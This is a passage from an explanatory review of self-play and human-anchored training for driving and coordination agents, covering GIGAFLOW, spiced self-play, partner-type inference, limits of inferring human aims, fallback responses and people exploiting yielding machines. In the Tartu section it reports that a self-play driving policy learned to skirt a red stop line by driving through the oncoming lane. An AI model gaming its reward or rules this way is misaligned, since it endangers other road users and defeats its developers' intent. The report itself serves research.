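Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving policy at Apple without any recordings of people (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in simulated traffic, about 9,500 years of driving. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, completed the run on one machine with eight graphics processors in less than ten days. They estimate a cost of under $5 per million kilometres, which puts the whole run at less than $8,000.

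One network controls every road user in GIGAFLOW, but the simulator makes each one a truck, car, cyclist or pedestrian and gives it its own reward weights. As a result, some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. An agent sees the others' positions and speeds but not their weights or destinations, so it has to cope with careful and reckless drivers that look the same at first. Having a single network play all these partners serves some of the same purpose as the partner pools under the first view.

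The developers also wrote much of the highway code into the reward. Agents gain reward for reaching a destination and keeping to their lane, and lose it for collisions, harsh acceleration, and running red lights or stop signs. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine such terms, each tuned individually. GIGAFLOW also mirrors some of its maps, which turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. Agents therefore can't rely on a habit of keeping right and have to follow the lanes instead, an effect similar to that of Other-Play.

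The finished policy beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On nuPlan, which takes its scenes from recorded human driving, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute all 15 to bad starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. On Waymax, which also uses recorded scenes, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

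In *DriveZero* (2026), He, Hu and colleagues at the carmaker Xiaomi also describe a driving policy, trained with self-play, that has controlled a small fleet in real traffic, including on a crowded city road. Human driving logs supplied the starting scenes and destinations, but the policy did not learn by imitating the drivers. The paper gives no collision or intervention rates for these drives, so it shows that such a policy can drive among people but not how well.

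The benchmark scores are good evidence of skill but weaker evidence that the policy shares people's conventions. In nuPlan and Waymax, the other cars follow versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that mainly sets a car's speed from the gap to the car in front. These cars have no expectations for the agent to violate. *DriveZero* reports that adding self-play to its training brought little benefit on nuPlan, and attributes this to the benchmark's formula-driven traffic, which doesn't reward more natural interaction.

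GIGAFLOW's agents also averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents, but that figure comes from self-play, where every driver was a copy of the same agent with its rewards set to put safety first.

### What went wrong in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu. Their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100 on the standard test routes of CARLA, the third benchmark, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. On Waymax, the better of the two collided in 2.2% of scenes, compared with 0.43% for GIGAFLOW.

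These scores don't refute the case for self-play. The networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and the better policy had trained on only 57 years of driving. Many of its lost points were also unrelated to other drivers. For example, most of the red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected occurred because CARLA defines a violation differently from their simulator. In another 16%, the car had learned to avoid the red stop line by driving around it through the oncoming lane.

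In 63 scenes on the Tartu map, Sisask and colleagues had two cars under the same policy approach a junction, one on the main road and one on a side road with a yield line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome in only one scene. The two copies of the policy had a reliable way to settle who went first, but it wasn't the yield line. A person on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

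The cars also behaved inconsistently with pedestrians. They stopped in 39% of scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, and drove past in front of the pedestrian in 15% of scenes where one was already crossing.

Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating. In CARLA, the car sometimes pulled out to pass while another car was coming towards it. Both braked in time, but neither then moved to clear the way, and the car stayed stuck.

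The simulator had no reward for yielding at a line, partly because Sisask and colleagues could not find a general way to calculate whether a car had yielded. This is a problem for the GIGAFLOW approach because developers can replace human data with reward terms only for conventions they know about and can turn into a formula.

### Diplomacy and the penalty for leaving human habits

The board game Diplomacy has rules but, unlike driving, no written code of conduct for an agent to start from. Seven players each command a European power, write their moves in secret and reveal them together. The game is mixed-motive because players need one another's support to take territory, yet each wants to come out ahead. A player's success depends heavily on whom the others choose to help or attack, so self-play lacks the guarantee it has in Go.

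Cornelisse and colleagues cite earlier research in which Diplomacy agents trained from scratch by self-play developed conventions that worked poorly with human partners. Researchers later penalized agents for departing from a reference policy based on human play, both during training and when the agents searched for their next move. These agents coordinated better with people.

In its standard form, such an agent chooses its policy π to maximize

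expected reward − λ × D(π, τ), where

D(π, τ) = the sum over actions a of π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a)).

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and τ(a) is the probability that the human anchor assigns to that action in the same situation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the agent acts exactly like the anchor, and grows when the agent often does things that people rarely do. λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to stay close to people.

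If Q(a) is the reward the agent expects from action a, the best policy makes

π(a) proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

The agent therefore starts from human habits and adjusts them according to what is at stake. Suppose it reaches the one-lane bridge second, where people wait 95% of the time, and thinks there is only a 1% chance that the other driver goes. Its expected loss is 1 if it goes and 1.99 if it waits. Without the penalty, it would always go. With λ at 1, it goes about 12% of the time, because the gain from going is too small to outweigh the human habit of waiting. If the other driver had a 50% chance of going, the expected loss would be 50 for going and 1.5 for waiting, and the agent would almost never go, even if most people did.

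The anchor influences the agent's choice most when the options are about equally good, which is where conventions matter. When one option is much worse, the difference in reward determines the choice.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data such an anchor needs in driving. They call their two-stage method spiced self-play because a small amount of human data changes the whole result, as spice does in a dish.

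1. They train a network to imitate human drivers. The recordings come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic scenes, and they use only the path of the recording car, with an expert at the wheel. Two hundred scenes make 30 minutes. They then freeze this network, which becomes the anchor.
2. They train a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 1 for colliding or leaving the road. There are no terms for lanes, comfort or traffic lights.

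In the second stage, the policy minimizes

self-play loss + 0.075 × average of D(τ, π),

where the average covers the situations that the policy gets into during training. The Hanabi hybrids of Chirra and colleagues work in a similar way, with a written program in place of the human anchor.

τ and π appear in the reverse order from the Diplomacy formula, so this penalty is largest when the agent almost never does something that people often do. If people wait at the bridge 90% of the time and the agent waits 2% of the time, D is about 3.2. If the agent waits half the time, D falls to about 0.37.

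Cornelisse and colleagues tested each policy by having it control one car in 10,000 new scenes, where everyone else repeated their recorded movements. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the agent was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The table gives percentages of scenes.

| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
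| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data had no clear further effect. A model trained only to imitate 52 days of recordings had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6%. The anchored policies also had milder crashes. In the tests, the policy without human data had about 50 at-fault collisions that changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, while an anchored policy had about one.

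The other columns are less favourable. With ten minutes of data, total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%, and every anchored policy left the road about twice as often as the one without an anchor. With 30 minutes, collisions fell but off-road driving rose by about as much, so the share of trips with neither problem hardly changed. That trade may still be worthwhile if the collisions would have hurt someone else, but it doesn't make the policy more competent overall.

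Subtracting the first column from the second gives the rate of collisions that were not the agent's fault. This was 0.6% without human data, 2.5% with ten minutes of it and 1.3% with 30 minutes. The anchored policies drive more slowly, averaging 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for the plain policy. Recorded cars can't brake for a slower car in front, so some of these collisions may come from the replayed traffic, which is a weak test. But people also run into cars that hesitate unexpectedly, and the at-fault rate leaves out any harm an agent causes in this way.

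Slower driving may also explain part of the improvement. Cornelisse and colleagues note that reward training favours finishing quickly, so a car trained by self-play alone rushes. The anchored cars kept longer following distances, avoided cutting in and yielded at intersections. These habits look like learned conventions, but a simple speeding penalty, which the study didn't test, might have prevented some of the same crashes.

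The experiment also doesn't show that GIGAFLOW needs an anchor, because the policy with the 2.1% rate had a bare reward, while GIGAFLOW's reward has terms for lanes, lights and comfort. The bare-reward policy also used some human data, since every training scene took its starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic.

The number of training scenes mattered more than the amount of driving data. In the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths, increasing the number of training scenes from ten to 50,000 reduced the at-fault rate from 34.6% to 2.6% for policies with a 30-minute anchor, and from 46.2% to 4.9% for policies without an anchor.

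### A larger reference model

On its own, the anchor trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes with replayed traffic. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much stronger reference model, with about 3.2 million parameters, trained on many recorded scenes. The reference model's input covers every road user in the scene, while the policy being trained receives only information about what is near its own car. The policy is also about 50 times smaller, so it takes little compute to run after training.

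The reference model affects training in two ways. The agent earns extra reward for each action according to how likely the reference model considers it:

reward = task reward + α × log(probability of the action under the reference model).

It also pays a penalty of β × D(π, reference model), in the same order as the Diplomacy formula.

Chang and colleagues tested the result on Waymo's realism benchmark, which compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic on features such as speed, distance to others and position on the road. Plain self-play scored 0.710, self-play with a small imitation anchor 0.716, and their method 0.741. The best pure imitation model scored 0.766. When the policy also controlled pedestrians and cyclists, their realism score rose from 0.648 with plain self-play to 0.729. However, the benchmark doesn't measure whether pedestrians use crosswalks or stay on the sidewalk.

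The penalty accounts for most of the gain. In a separate comparison, the score was 0.70 with the task reward alone, 0.73 with the penalty added, and 0.69 with the likelihood reward added instead. Rewarding only likely actions makes the agent repeat the most common one, whereas people in the same situation vary in what they do.

A large reference model may not be necessary either. Chang and colleagues replaced theirs with one a tenth the size. The smaller model scored only 0.64 for realism, but the policy trained with it still scored 0.73. Similarly, Cornelisse and colleagues' realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. Small imitation anchors helped much less in Chang and colleagues' study than in Cornelisse and colleagues', possibly because Chang and colleagues trained for 1 billion steps and Cornelisse and colleagues for 20 billion. Chang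 and colleagues don't report at-fault collisions with replayed traffic, so we can't tell from their results which method makes the safer driver.

### What a small anchor can and cannot supply

A little human data can be enough, because picking a convention takes much less information than learning to drive. Suppose a developer wants to know whether drivers at the bridge go by direction or by order of arrival, and drivers follow their rule 95% of the time. Each time the two rules disagree, seeing which one a driver follows multiplies the odds in favor of that rule by 19. Three observations in favor of the same rule turn even odds into almost 7,000 to 1. The agent can learn to drive through self-play, which already produces competent drivers that differ mainly in their habits.

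A small dataset will probably miss rare behaviour. If something happens about once in 100 hours of driving, such as a driver reversing out of a junction, a 30-minute recording has about a 0.5% chance of containing it, and a three-hour recording has about a 3% chance. The developer would need about 300 hours for a 95% chance of recording at least one example. In the 200 hardest scenes, 60 times as much data reduced the at-fault rate only slightly, from 2.6% with 30 minutes to 2.1% with 30 hours.

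The anchor can also mislead the agent in situations that the recordings don't cover. The imitation network still gives a probability to every action there, but these probabilities are guesses, and the penalty pulls the agent towards them. This may partly explain why the ten-minute anchor did harm.

Developers can invent some of the missing behaviour, as they did with GIGAFLOW's reckless drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest adding simulated road users who can't see the agent and training on human recordings in which nobody reacts to it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also suggest combining large-scale self-play with recorded driving. An anchor could then teach the agent ordinary conventions, and varied partners could expose it to surprising behaviour, though developers still have to think of that behaviour themselves.

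More hours of the same recordings won't help with people who aren't in them. The spiced anchor learned only from expert drivers in Waymo's own vehicles on American roads, so it has no examples of how nervous beginners drive or how pedestrians walk. Some of Tartu's residential junctions have no signs, and drivers there give way to traffic from the right, a rule the American recordings may seldom show. An agent with the wrong anchor would follow that anchor's conventions in Tartu as confidently as on American roads.

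## Whether an agent can tell that it has misread a person

An agent with an American anchor could still manage in Tartu if it noticed that drivers there weren't driving as it expected. Most of the five views depend on this kind of check. An agent trained to coordinate with anyone has to notice that it has picked the wrong convention. An assertive agent has to notice that the other driver isn't reacting, and one that takes the advantage has to notice that the commuter has stopped yielding. Only an agent that always gives way or keeps a fixed margin can do without it.

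### Measuring trust in a prediction

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed such a check for a small drone that shares a room with a walking person. The drone's human model gives each movement the person could make a value, according to how directly it leads to a place the person may be heading for. It then assumes that

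the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value of the action).

If β is 0, the person is equally likely to do anything, and if β is large, they almost always take the best action. Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the model fits. Someone who walks around a coffee spill that the drone can't see is behaving sensibly, but the drone's model predicts them badly because it doesn't include the spill.

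The drone considers about ten values of β. After each movement, it updates the probability of each value:

new probability of β ∝ old probability of β × probability of the movement under that β.

Between updates, the drone evens out these probabilities slightly so that older evidence counts for less. It then forecasts the person's position using all the values of β, weighted by their probabilities. As low values become more probable, the forecast spreads from a narrow path to a wide area. The drone rejects any point on its route where the chance of a collision is above 1%, so a wider forecast usually makes it keep farther from the person.

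A simpler version has only two values of β and five possible actions. Suppose the predicted action is worth 1 more than each of the others. With β at about 3.6, the model gives it a probability of 0.9 and each other action 0.025. With β at 0, which represents a failed model, every action has a probability of 0.2. If the agent starts with 95% trust in the good model and the person does something unexpected, its trust falls to

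0.95 × 0.025 / (0.95 × 0.025 + 0.05 × 0.2) ≈ 70%.

| | Trust in the model | Chance of the predicted action | Chance of each other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 86.5% | 3.4% |
| After one surprise | 70% | 69.3% | 7.7% |
| After two surprises | 23% | 36.0% | 16.0% |

If stepping in front of the agent is one of the other actions, two surprises make its forecast probability almost five times as high. Each surprise divides the odds in favour of the model by 8, and each correct prediction multiplies them by 4.5, so trust in the model can also recover quickly.

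To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone crossed the same space. They compared the updating drone with one that always trusted its model and one that always doubted it. When people walked straight to a place the drone knew about, all three did about equally well. When people stepped around an unseen coffee spill, the updating drone almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer to the person and took longer. When people went on to a destination missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster.

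Constant doubt wasn't the safest policy, possibly because a forecast spread over a large area gives each spot only a small probability, which can fall below the 1% limit even where the person is about to step. The tests used replayed human movements, so they don't show how the method performs when people respond to the drone. The method itself assumes that people don't respond.

### What the check can miss

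The update treats each observation as separate evidence, but an agent that checks ten times a second may count one sidestep as several surprises. The agent will also raise false alarms, because in the example even a person whom the model describes perfectly will do two unexpected things in a row about once every 110 actions.

At the one-lane bridge, the bigger danger is that the agent may see nothing surprising until the oncoming driver enters the bridge, which is too late. Suppose the chance that the driver goes is 0.5% under a good model and 50% under a failed one. If the agent is 95% confident that its model is good, the overall chance is about 3%, which is above the 2% threshold. The agent needs about 97% confidence before it goes, and watching the driver approach won't provide it if everyone slows down for the narrow bridge anyway.

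If an agent can't see a person, as when Waymo's car lost sight of the traffic officer, it can't see them do anything it didn't expect. It should not treat this lack of surprises as evidence that its model of the person is right.

### Working out what kind of partner it has

Falling trust shows that a model is failing but not which model would do better. Many recent coordination agents therefore keep several models of their partner and act on the one that fits best. *ReCollab* (2025), for example, uses a language model to sort the partner in two-agent cooperative games into one of a fixed list of types. In Cross-Environment Co-Play, Zhang and colleagues could read a partner's skill level from the agent's internal representation.

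*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces an agent called TALENTS, which infers its partner's strategy in a harder version of Overcooked:

1. The developers record games between many artificial agents and train a network to predict each player's next actions from a compressed description of its behaviour.
2. They group similar descriptions into clusters, each of which represents one type of partner.
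3. They train a single agent with simulated partners of every type, and give it the partner's type as an input.
4. During a real game, each cluster predicts the partner's next action. The agent gives more weight to clusters that predicted well, and plays as if its partner belonged to the leading one.

In the study, 119 people played online with TALENTS and two other agents trained on varied partners. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others. The developers slowed all the agents to human speed, since people took only three or four actions in the time an agent could take ten. The result supports the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from inferring people's types.

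In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) train a separate policy for each group of similar partners. Their agent infers what its partner intends to do next, such as taking an onion from a particular pile, and switches to whichever policy suits that intention.

A small game from the same study shows how quickly this can work. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and presses one of four buttons. Bob sees the button and either guesses the number, gaining 1 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong, or passes for 0. He then learns the number, and they play 16 rounds. If Alice uses a different button for each number, there are 24 possible codes. Bob knows the whole code once he has seen three different numbers, which takes 4.3 rounds on average, and he can pass safely until then.

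A cook in Overcooked loses time by waiting, so the agent starts with a randomly chosen policy and reconsiders that choice at every step. In six of seven kitchens, it matched or beat an agent that used the same policy with every partner. It did so in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. Ni and colleagues tested it only with artificial partners.

Agents with memory may also learn to model partners without any of these mechanisms. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) argues that they do so when the best way to play depends on the partner.

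### Partners who change type or fit none

An agent that simply adds up evidence will be slow to notice a change. Suppose there are two types of partner, and each action favours the true one by a factor of 4.5. After 20 actions of the first type, the agent needs another 20 of the second type to get back to even odds. TALENTS avoids this by redistributing a small share α of the weight after every step:

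new weight = (1 − α) × weight after the evidence + α / number of types.

With α at 5%, neither type's weight can fall below 2.5%, and the second type has the larger weight after three actions. The developers tested the redistribution by replacing the agent's partner halfway through a game. A version of TALENTS without the redistribution failed to adapt to the new partner and earned less in the second half.

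Looking only at a partner's recent behaviour helps the agent adapt when the partner changes strategy, but makes it more likely to pick the wrong type for that partner. Ni and colleagues found that longer windows of behaviour generally gave better scores. But the partners in their test didn't switch strategies partway through, so the test didn't show the drawback of a long window.

A third approach is to interrupt the agent when its teammate does something it didn't expect. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), the agent estimates which task its teammate is working on. If the teammate does something that contradicts a stable, confident estimate, the agent can drop what it is doing and have a language model make a new plan. A waiting period after each interruption keeps the agent from changing plans constantly.

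A person who fits none of the types is harder to handle, because these methods mostly compare types with each other. If one type gave the person's last action a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.1%, both predicted it badly, but the odds favoring the first type over the second still increase tenfold. After a few such actions, the agent is nearly certain of a type that describes the person poorly.

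The TALENTS paper says that its agent will do no worse with a new kind of partner than the best response to the closest known type would. This guarantee is limited because the closest type may still be very different from the person. The underlying theorem is also about how well the agent predicts, not how many soups the team delivers. The paper acknowledges that TALENTS can generalize only to partners who behave like those in its training data.

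One remedy is to add a "none of these" type that gives every action the same probability. This type gains weight whenever all the others predict worse than chance. Fisac and colleagues get a similar effect by estimating the person's destination and β together. If the person isn't heading for any known destination, the estimate of β falls for every known destination and the forecast spreads out.

### Why behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's aims

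Even an agent that is never surprised can be wrong about what a person wants. A commuter who always stops at a bridge to let a driverless car cross first may enjoy being courteous, may be afraid of driverless cars, or may think the bridge is narrower than it is. The agent predicts the same stop in each case, but the frightened commuter might be much happier to go first.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person by a set of aims and a planner, which is everything that turns those aims into actions, including biases and mistakes:

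behaviour = planner(aims).

For any behaviour and any aims, some planner connects the two. Three extreme explanations therefore fit everything a person does:

- The person has no aims, and the planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and the planner is perfect.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and the planner always picks the worst option.

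More observations don't help, because the problem remains even if the agent can predict the person perfectly in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. The three extreme explanations are about as simple as possible, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is, which probably makes it more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person has the opposite aims and pursues them as badly as possible, gives one about equally simple.

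This matters more for some of the five views than for others. An agent that only has to avoid a collision needs to know what the person will do, not why. But an agent needs to know the person's aims if it defers to what they seem to want, counts their losses in a courtesy term, or tries to treat them fairly.

Aims also matter for prediction when the situation is new. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study this for AI systems that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In one example, two possible internal models of a medical AI fit all its past decisions but lead to opposite treatments for patients taking a new drug that changes their blood pressure. Past behaviour can sometimes rule out actions in a new setting, but it often can't show which one the system will choose. The same difficulty should apply to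 people, whose reasoning is probably less tidy.

### Added assumptions and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think inferring what people want is hopeless. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as a mistake. An agent would need some of these assumptions built in.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases with few assumptions. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An agent whose model allows only for random errors can't tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is fairly good at those tasks or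 that the agent knows the person's aims in some of them.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" reports tests on simulated people with built-in biases, such as overconfidence or short-sightedness. An agent that learned how a person plans could infer what the person wanted better than one that assumed the wrong bias. But this benefit was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network that only approximated planning. The paper concludes that, for the foreseeable future, agents will need some knowledge of human biases as well as data.

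An agent can also assume that it knows a person's aims and infer the person's flaws. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind the risk or may not have noticed the ice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) assume that the driver wants to arrive without crashing, and work out what the driver tends to overlook. In ten traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings, the method recovered the attention habits of simulated drivers, but it needed at least 12 minutes of driving from each one. That might suit a car that learns about its regular driver, but a stranger at the bridge is gone in seconds. Banerjee and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on real drivers.

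Another assumption sets a zero point for the person's rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that an agent can identify those rewards exactly if it knows one way of behaving that, in every situation, would be worth nothing to the person on average. The agent can't learn this from the person's behaviour, so the developer has to supply it.

Response times provide evidence that choices alone don't. In a common psychological model, a person builds up evidence for two options until one reaches a threshold, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick choice. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) found that adding response times to choices improved predictions in an experiment on rewards received at different dates. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) suggests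 that response times help most when preferences are strong, because choices then carry less information. If one driver waves the agent across at once and another hesitates first, the first driver probably minds waiting less. But the second may just have been looking at the radio, so the agent also has to assume that the delay came from making the decision.

In principle, the agent could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and stays in the game. She may want to win and expect to, based on her cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but a printout of her reasoning would show which explanation is right. Nobody has such a printout for a human brain, and even with one, someone would still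 have to work out what its symbols meant.

### What to do after noticing a mistake

An agent that detects a failing model has five main options.

| Response | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Widen the margin | Space to move away | In a crowd, no route may be left |
| Stop | A place where it is safe to stay | The stop surprises or blocks other people |
| Ask the person | A shared signal and time for an answer | The person misunderstands or answers wrongly |
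| Signal its own intention | A person who is watching | The person misses or misreads the signal |
| Hand over control | Somebody ready to take over | That person needs too long to understand the situation |

Widening the margin is a good first response because the agent doesn't need to know why its model failed, and a false alarm does little harm. In the example with five actions, an agent could slow down and move away at 70% trust, and stop only at 23%.

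Asking is the most direct way to learn a person's aims, and it works best with a principal who has time to answer. A shopping agent can ask its user whether a low price matters more than quick delivery. The answer is imperfect evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. On the road, the question itself may be unclear, since some drivers flash their headlights to mean "go ahead" and others to mean "I'm coming through".

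Signalling lets the person predict the agent. The agent may not know which rule the driver at the bridge follows, but if it visibly stops well short and turns on its hazard lights, the driver can work out that it is waiting. Chirra and colleagues describe a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote for Overcooked V2. The program has the cook who knows the recipe first hold up the right ingredient, a signal that a stranger may not understand. If the partner shows no sign of activity for long enough, the cook goes to press the recipe button, which carries a penalty but is much clearer. The program doesn't try to work out why the partner failed to respond.

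Handing over to a human makes sense if the human reads people better than the agent does, but it takes time. If a remote operator needs ten seconds to understand the scene, a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 150 metres before getting help. Handing over is therefore more useful once the car has stopped safely, for instance when facing an officer whose gestures it can't interpret.

### When stopping is dangerous

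Stopping as a fallback can injure someone behind the agent. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway, 30 metres apart, and the agent in front brakes as hard as it can. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes equally hard, they need a gap of 45 metres, so they will hit the agent. If the agent slows at 2 m/s² instead, the gap shrinks by only about 2 metres before the driver responds.

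Some places are also unsafe to stay in, such as a railway crossing or the path of an ambulance. If the agent is already on the one-lane bridge when it sees that the oncoming driver isn't waiting, it may have to brake to avoid a crash. But staying there blocks both directions, so it should then reverse if the road behind is clear.

People may also take a stopped car as permission to cross. Suppose the agent driving a car stops for a pedestrian because its trust in its model of that person has fallen to 23%. The pedestrian then does two things the model predicted, and the agent's trust recovers to 86%. If the agent sets off again, it may do so just as the pedestrian steps into the road, having seen the car stop. Once an agent has stopped for someone, it should stay stopped until that person has crossed or clearly decided not to, even if its model seems to be working again.

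Some tasks may also be unsafe for an agent to stop partway through. If it stops while carrying one end of a heavy table, its partner may not be able to hold the other end for long. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new. The agent needs to plan its fallback before it starts such a task, for example by picking places along the way where it can put the table down.

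## Whether people take advantage of machines that give way

Even if an agent always has a safe place to stop, giving way may delay it more once people know it will stop, because more of them may take advantage of it. Suppose a driverless car passes 20 people waiting to cross on each trip, and loses 6 seconds whenever one of them steps out in front of it. If 10% step out, the trip takes 12 seconds longer. If people learn that the car always stops and 80% step out, it takes 96 seconds longer.

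### The bridge experiment

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) tested this with an online game. Each of 55 people drove towards a one-lane bridge 20 times while a virtual self-driving car approached from the other end. Whichever car started closer to the bridge had the right of way, and each person started closer in half the rounds. A round paid 13 cents, minus 1 cent for every two seconds the person took to cross.

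For 18 of these people, the self-driving car was always cautious. It waited if it had started farther away. If it had started closer, it set off but backed up when the person drove onto the bridge anyway. The other 37 faced a car that behaved the same way until they pushed in, then punished them in the next round. Once they respected the right of way again, the car went back to cooperating.

Punishing someone can be expensive for the punisher too. A car that blocks the bridge forever certainly punishes the other driver, but it never gets across itself. Cooper and colleagues therefore looked for the punishment that costs the car least. Like the planner that Sadigh and colleagues built for assertive cars, their method assumes that the driver makes the best response to whatever the car does. It adds a cap, θ, on what the driver can earn. The car chooses

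the plan that maximizes its own reward, given the driver's best response, among plans that leave the driver with at most θ.

They call this a Stackelberg punishment, because the same calculation without the cap gives what game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. They computed it in three steps:

1. They simplified the game to four positions for each car (start, before the bridge, on the bridge, finish) and up to ten decisions each. This gave a tree of about 2.6 million possible situations.
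2. Working backwards from the end of the game, a program found which pairs of rewards the car could bring about from each situation. For each amount the driver might earn, it kept the pair that was best for the car.
3. At the start of the tree, the program picked the pair with the highest reward for the car among those that gave the driver no more than θ.

Cooper and colleagues set the cap at 2 cents, which is what a person earns by taking 22 seconds to cross. With that cap, the car's plan was to drive onto the bridge, hold the person up for 18 seconds and then finish crossing. Without a cap, its best plan would have been to go first every time.

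About 15% of people in each group never pushed in. Among the rest, all 16 people who faced the cautious car pushed in more than once, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced the punishing car (p = 0.0016). Most of those 17 stopped after a few punishments.

People who pushed in front of the cautious car mostly knew that they were being unfair:

| | Called their own driving fair | Called the car's driving fair |
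|---|---|---|
| Always-cautious car | 32% | 91% |
| Punishing car | 73% | 85% |

One participant said they did whatever served their own interest because the other car was "completely submissive". The punishing car lost little goodwill, as the difference between 91% and 85% was not statistically significant.

The experiment is good evidence that people will push in when it is safe and pays a little. On a real road, they would have to consider the risk of a crash. The punishing car honked while someone was pushing in and throughout each punishment, so the horn may explain part of the car's effect.

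The threat also depends on the driver meeting the same car again. In the simplified game, a driver earns roughly 12 cents by going first and 10 by waiting for the car. Pushing in gains the driver about 2 cents, while being punished costs about 9 cents compared with an average round. A driver who cares only about money should stop pushing in if the chance of another round is above 2/9, or about 22%. The chance is that high for a commuter who meets the same car every morning, but not for a driver who will never see it again.

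### Cooperation for money, in the United States and Japan

Someone might push in front of a machine because they don't trust it to cooperate, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to profit from that. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Karpus, Krüger and colleagues separated these motives with two short games, each played once for money.

In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between giving both players 70 points and taking 100, which leaves the first player with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so distrust can't explain a selfish choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

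The AI player cooperated as often as people in the same role had. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the 604 Americans from the earlier study. The table shows how many cooperated.

| | US, with a person | US, with AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with AI |
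|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The Americans trusted the AI as readily as they trusted a person, but they were far less likely to return its cooperation. The pattern was similar in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Among Americans who expected the other player to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a person and 54% with the AI.

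Guilt may be part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, compared with 2.5 among people in Japan.

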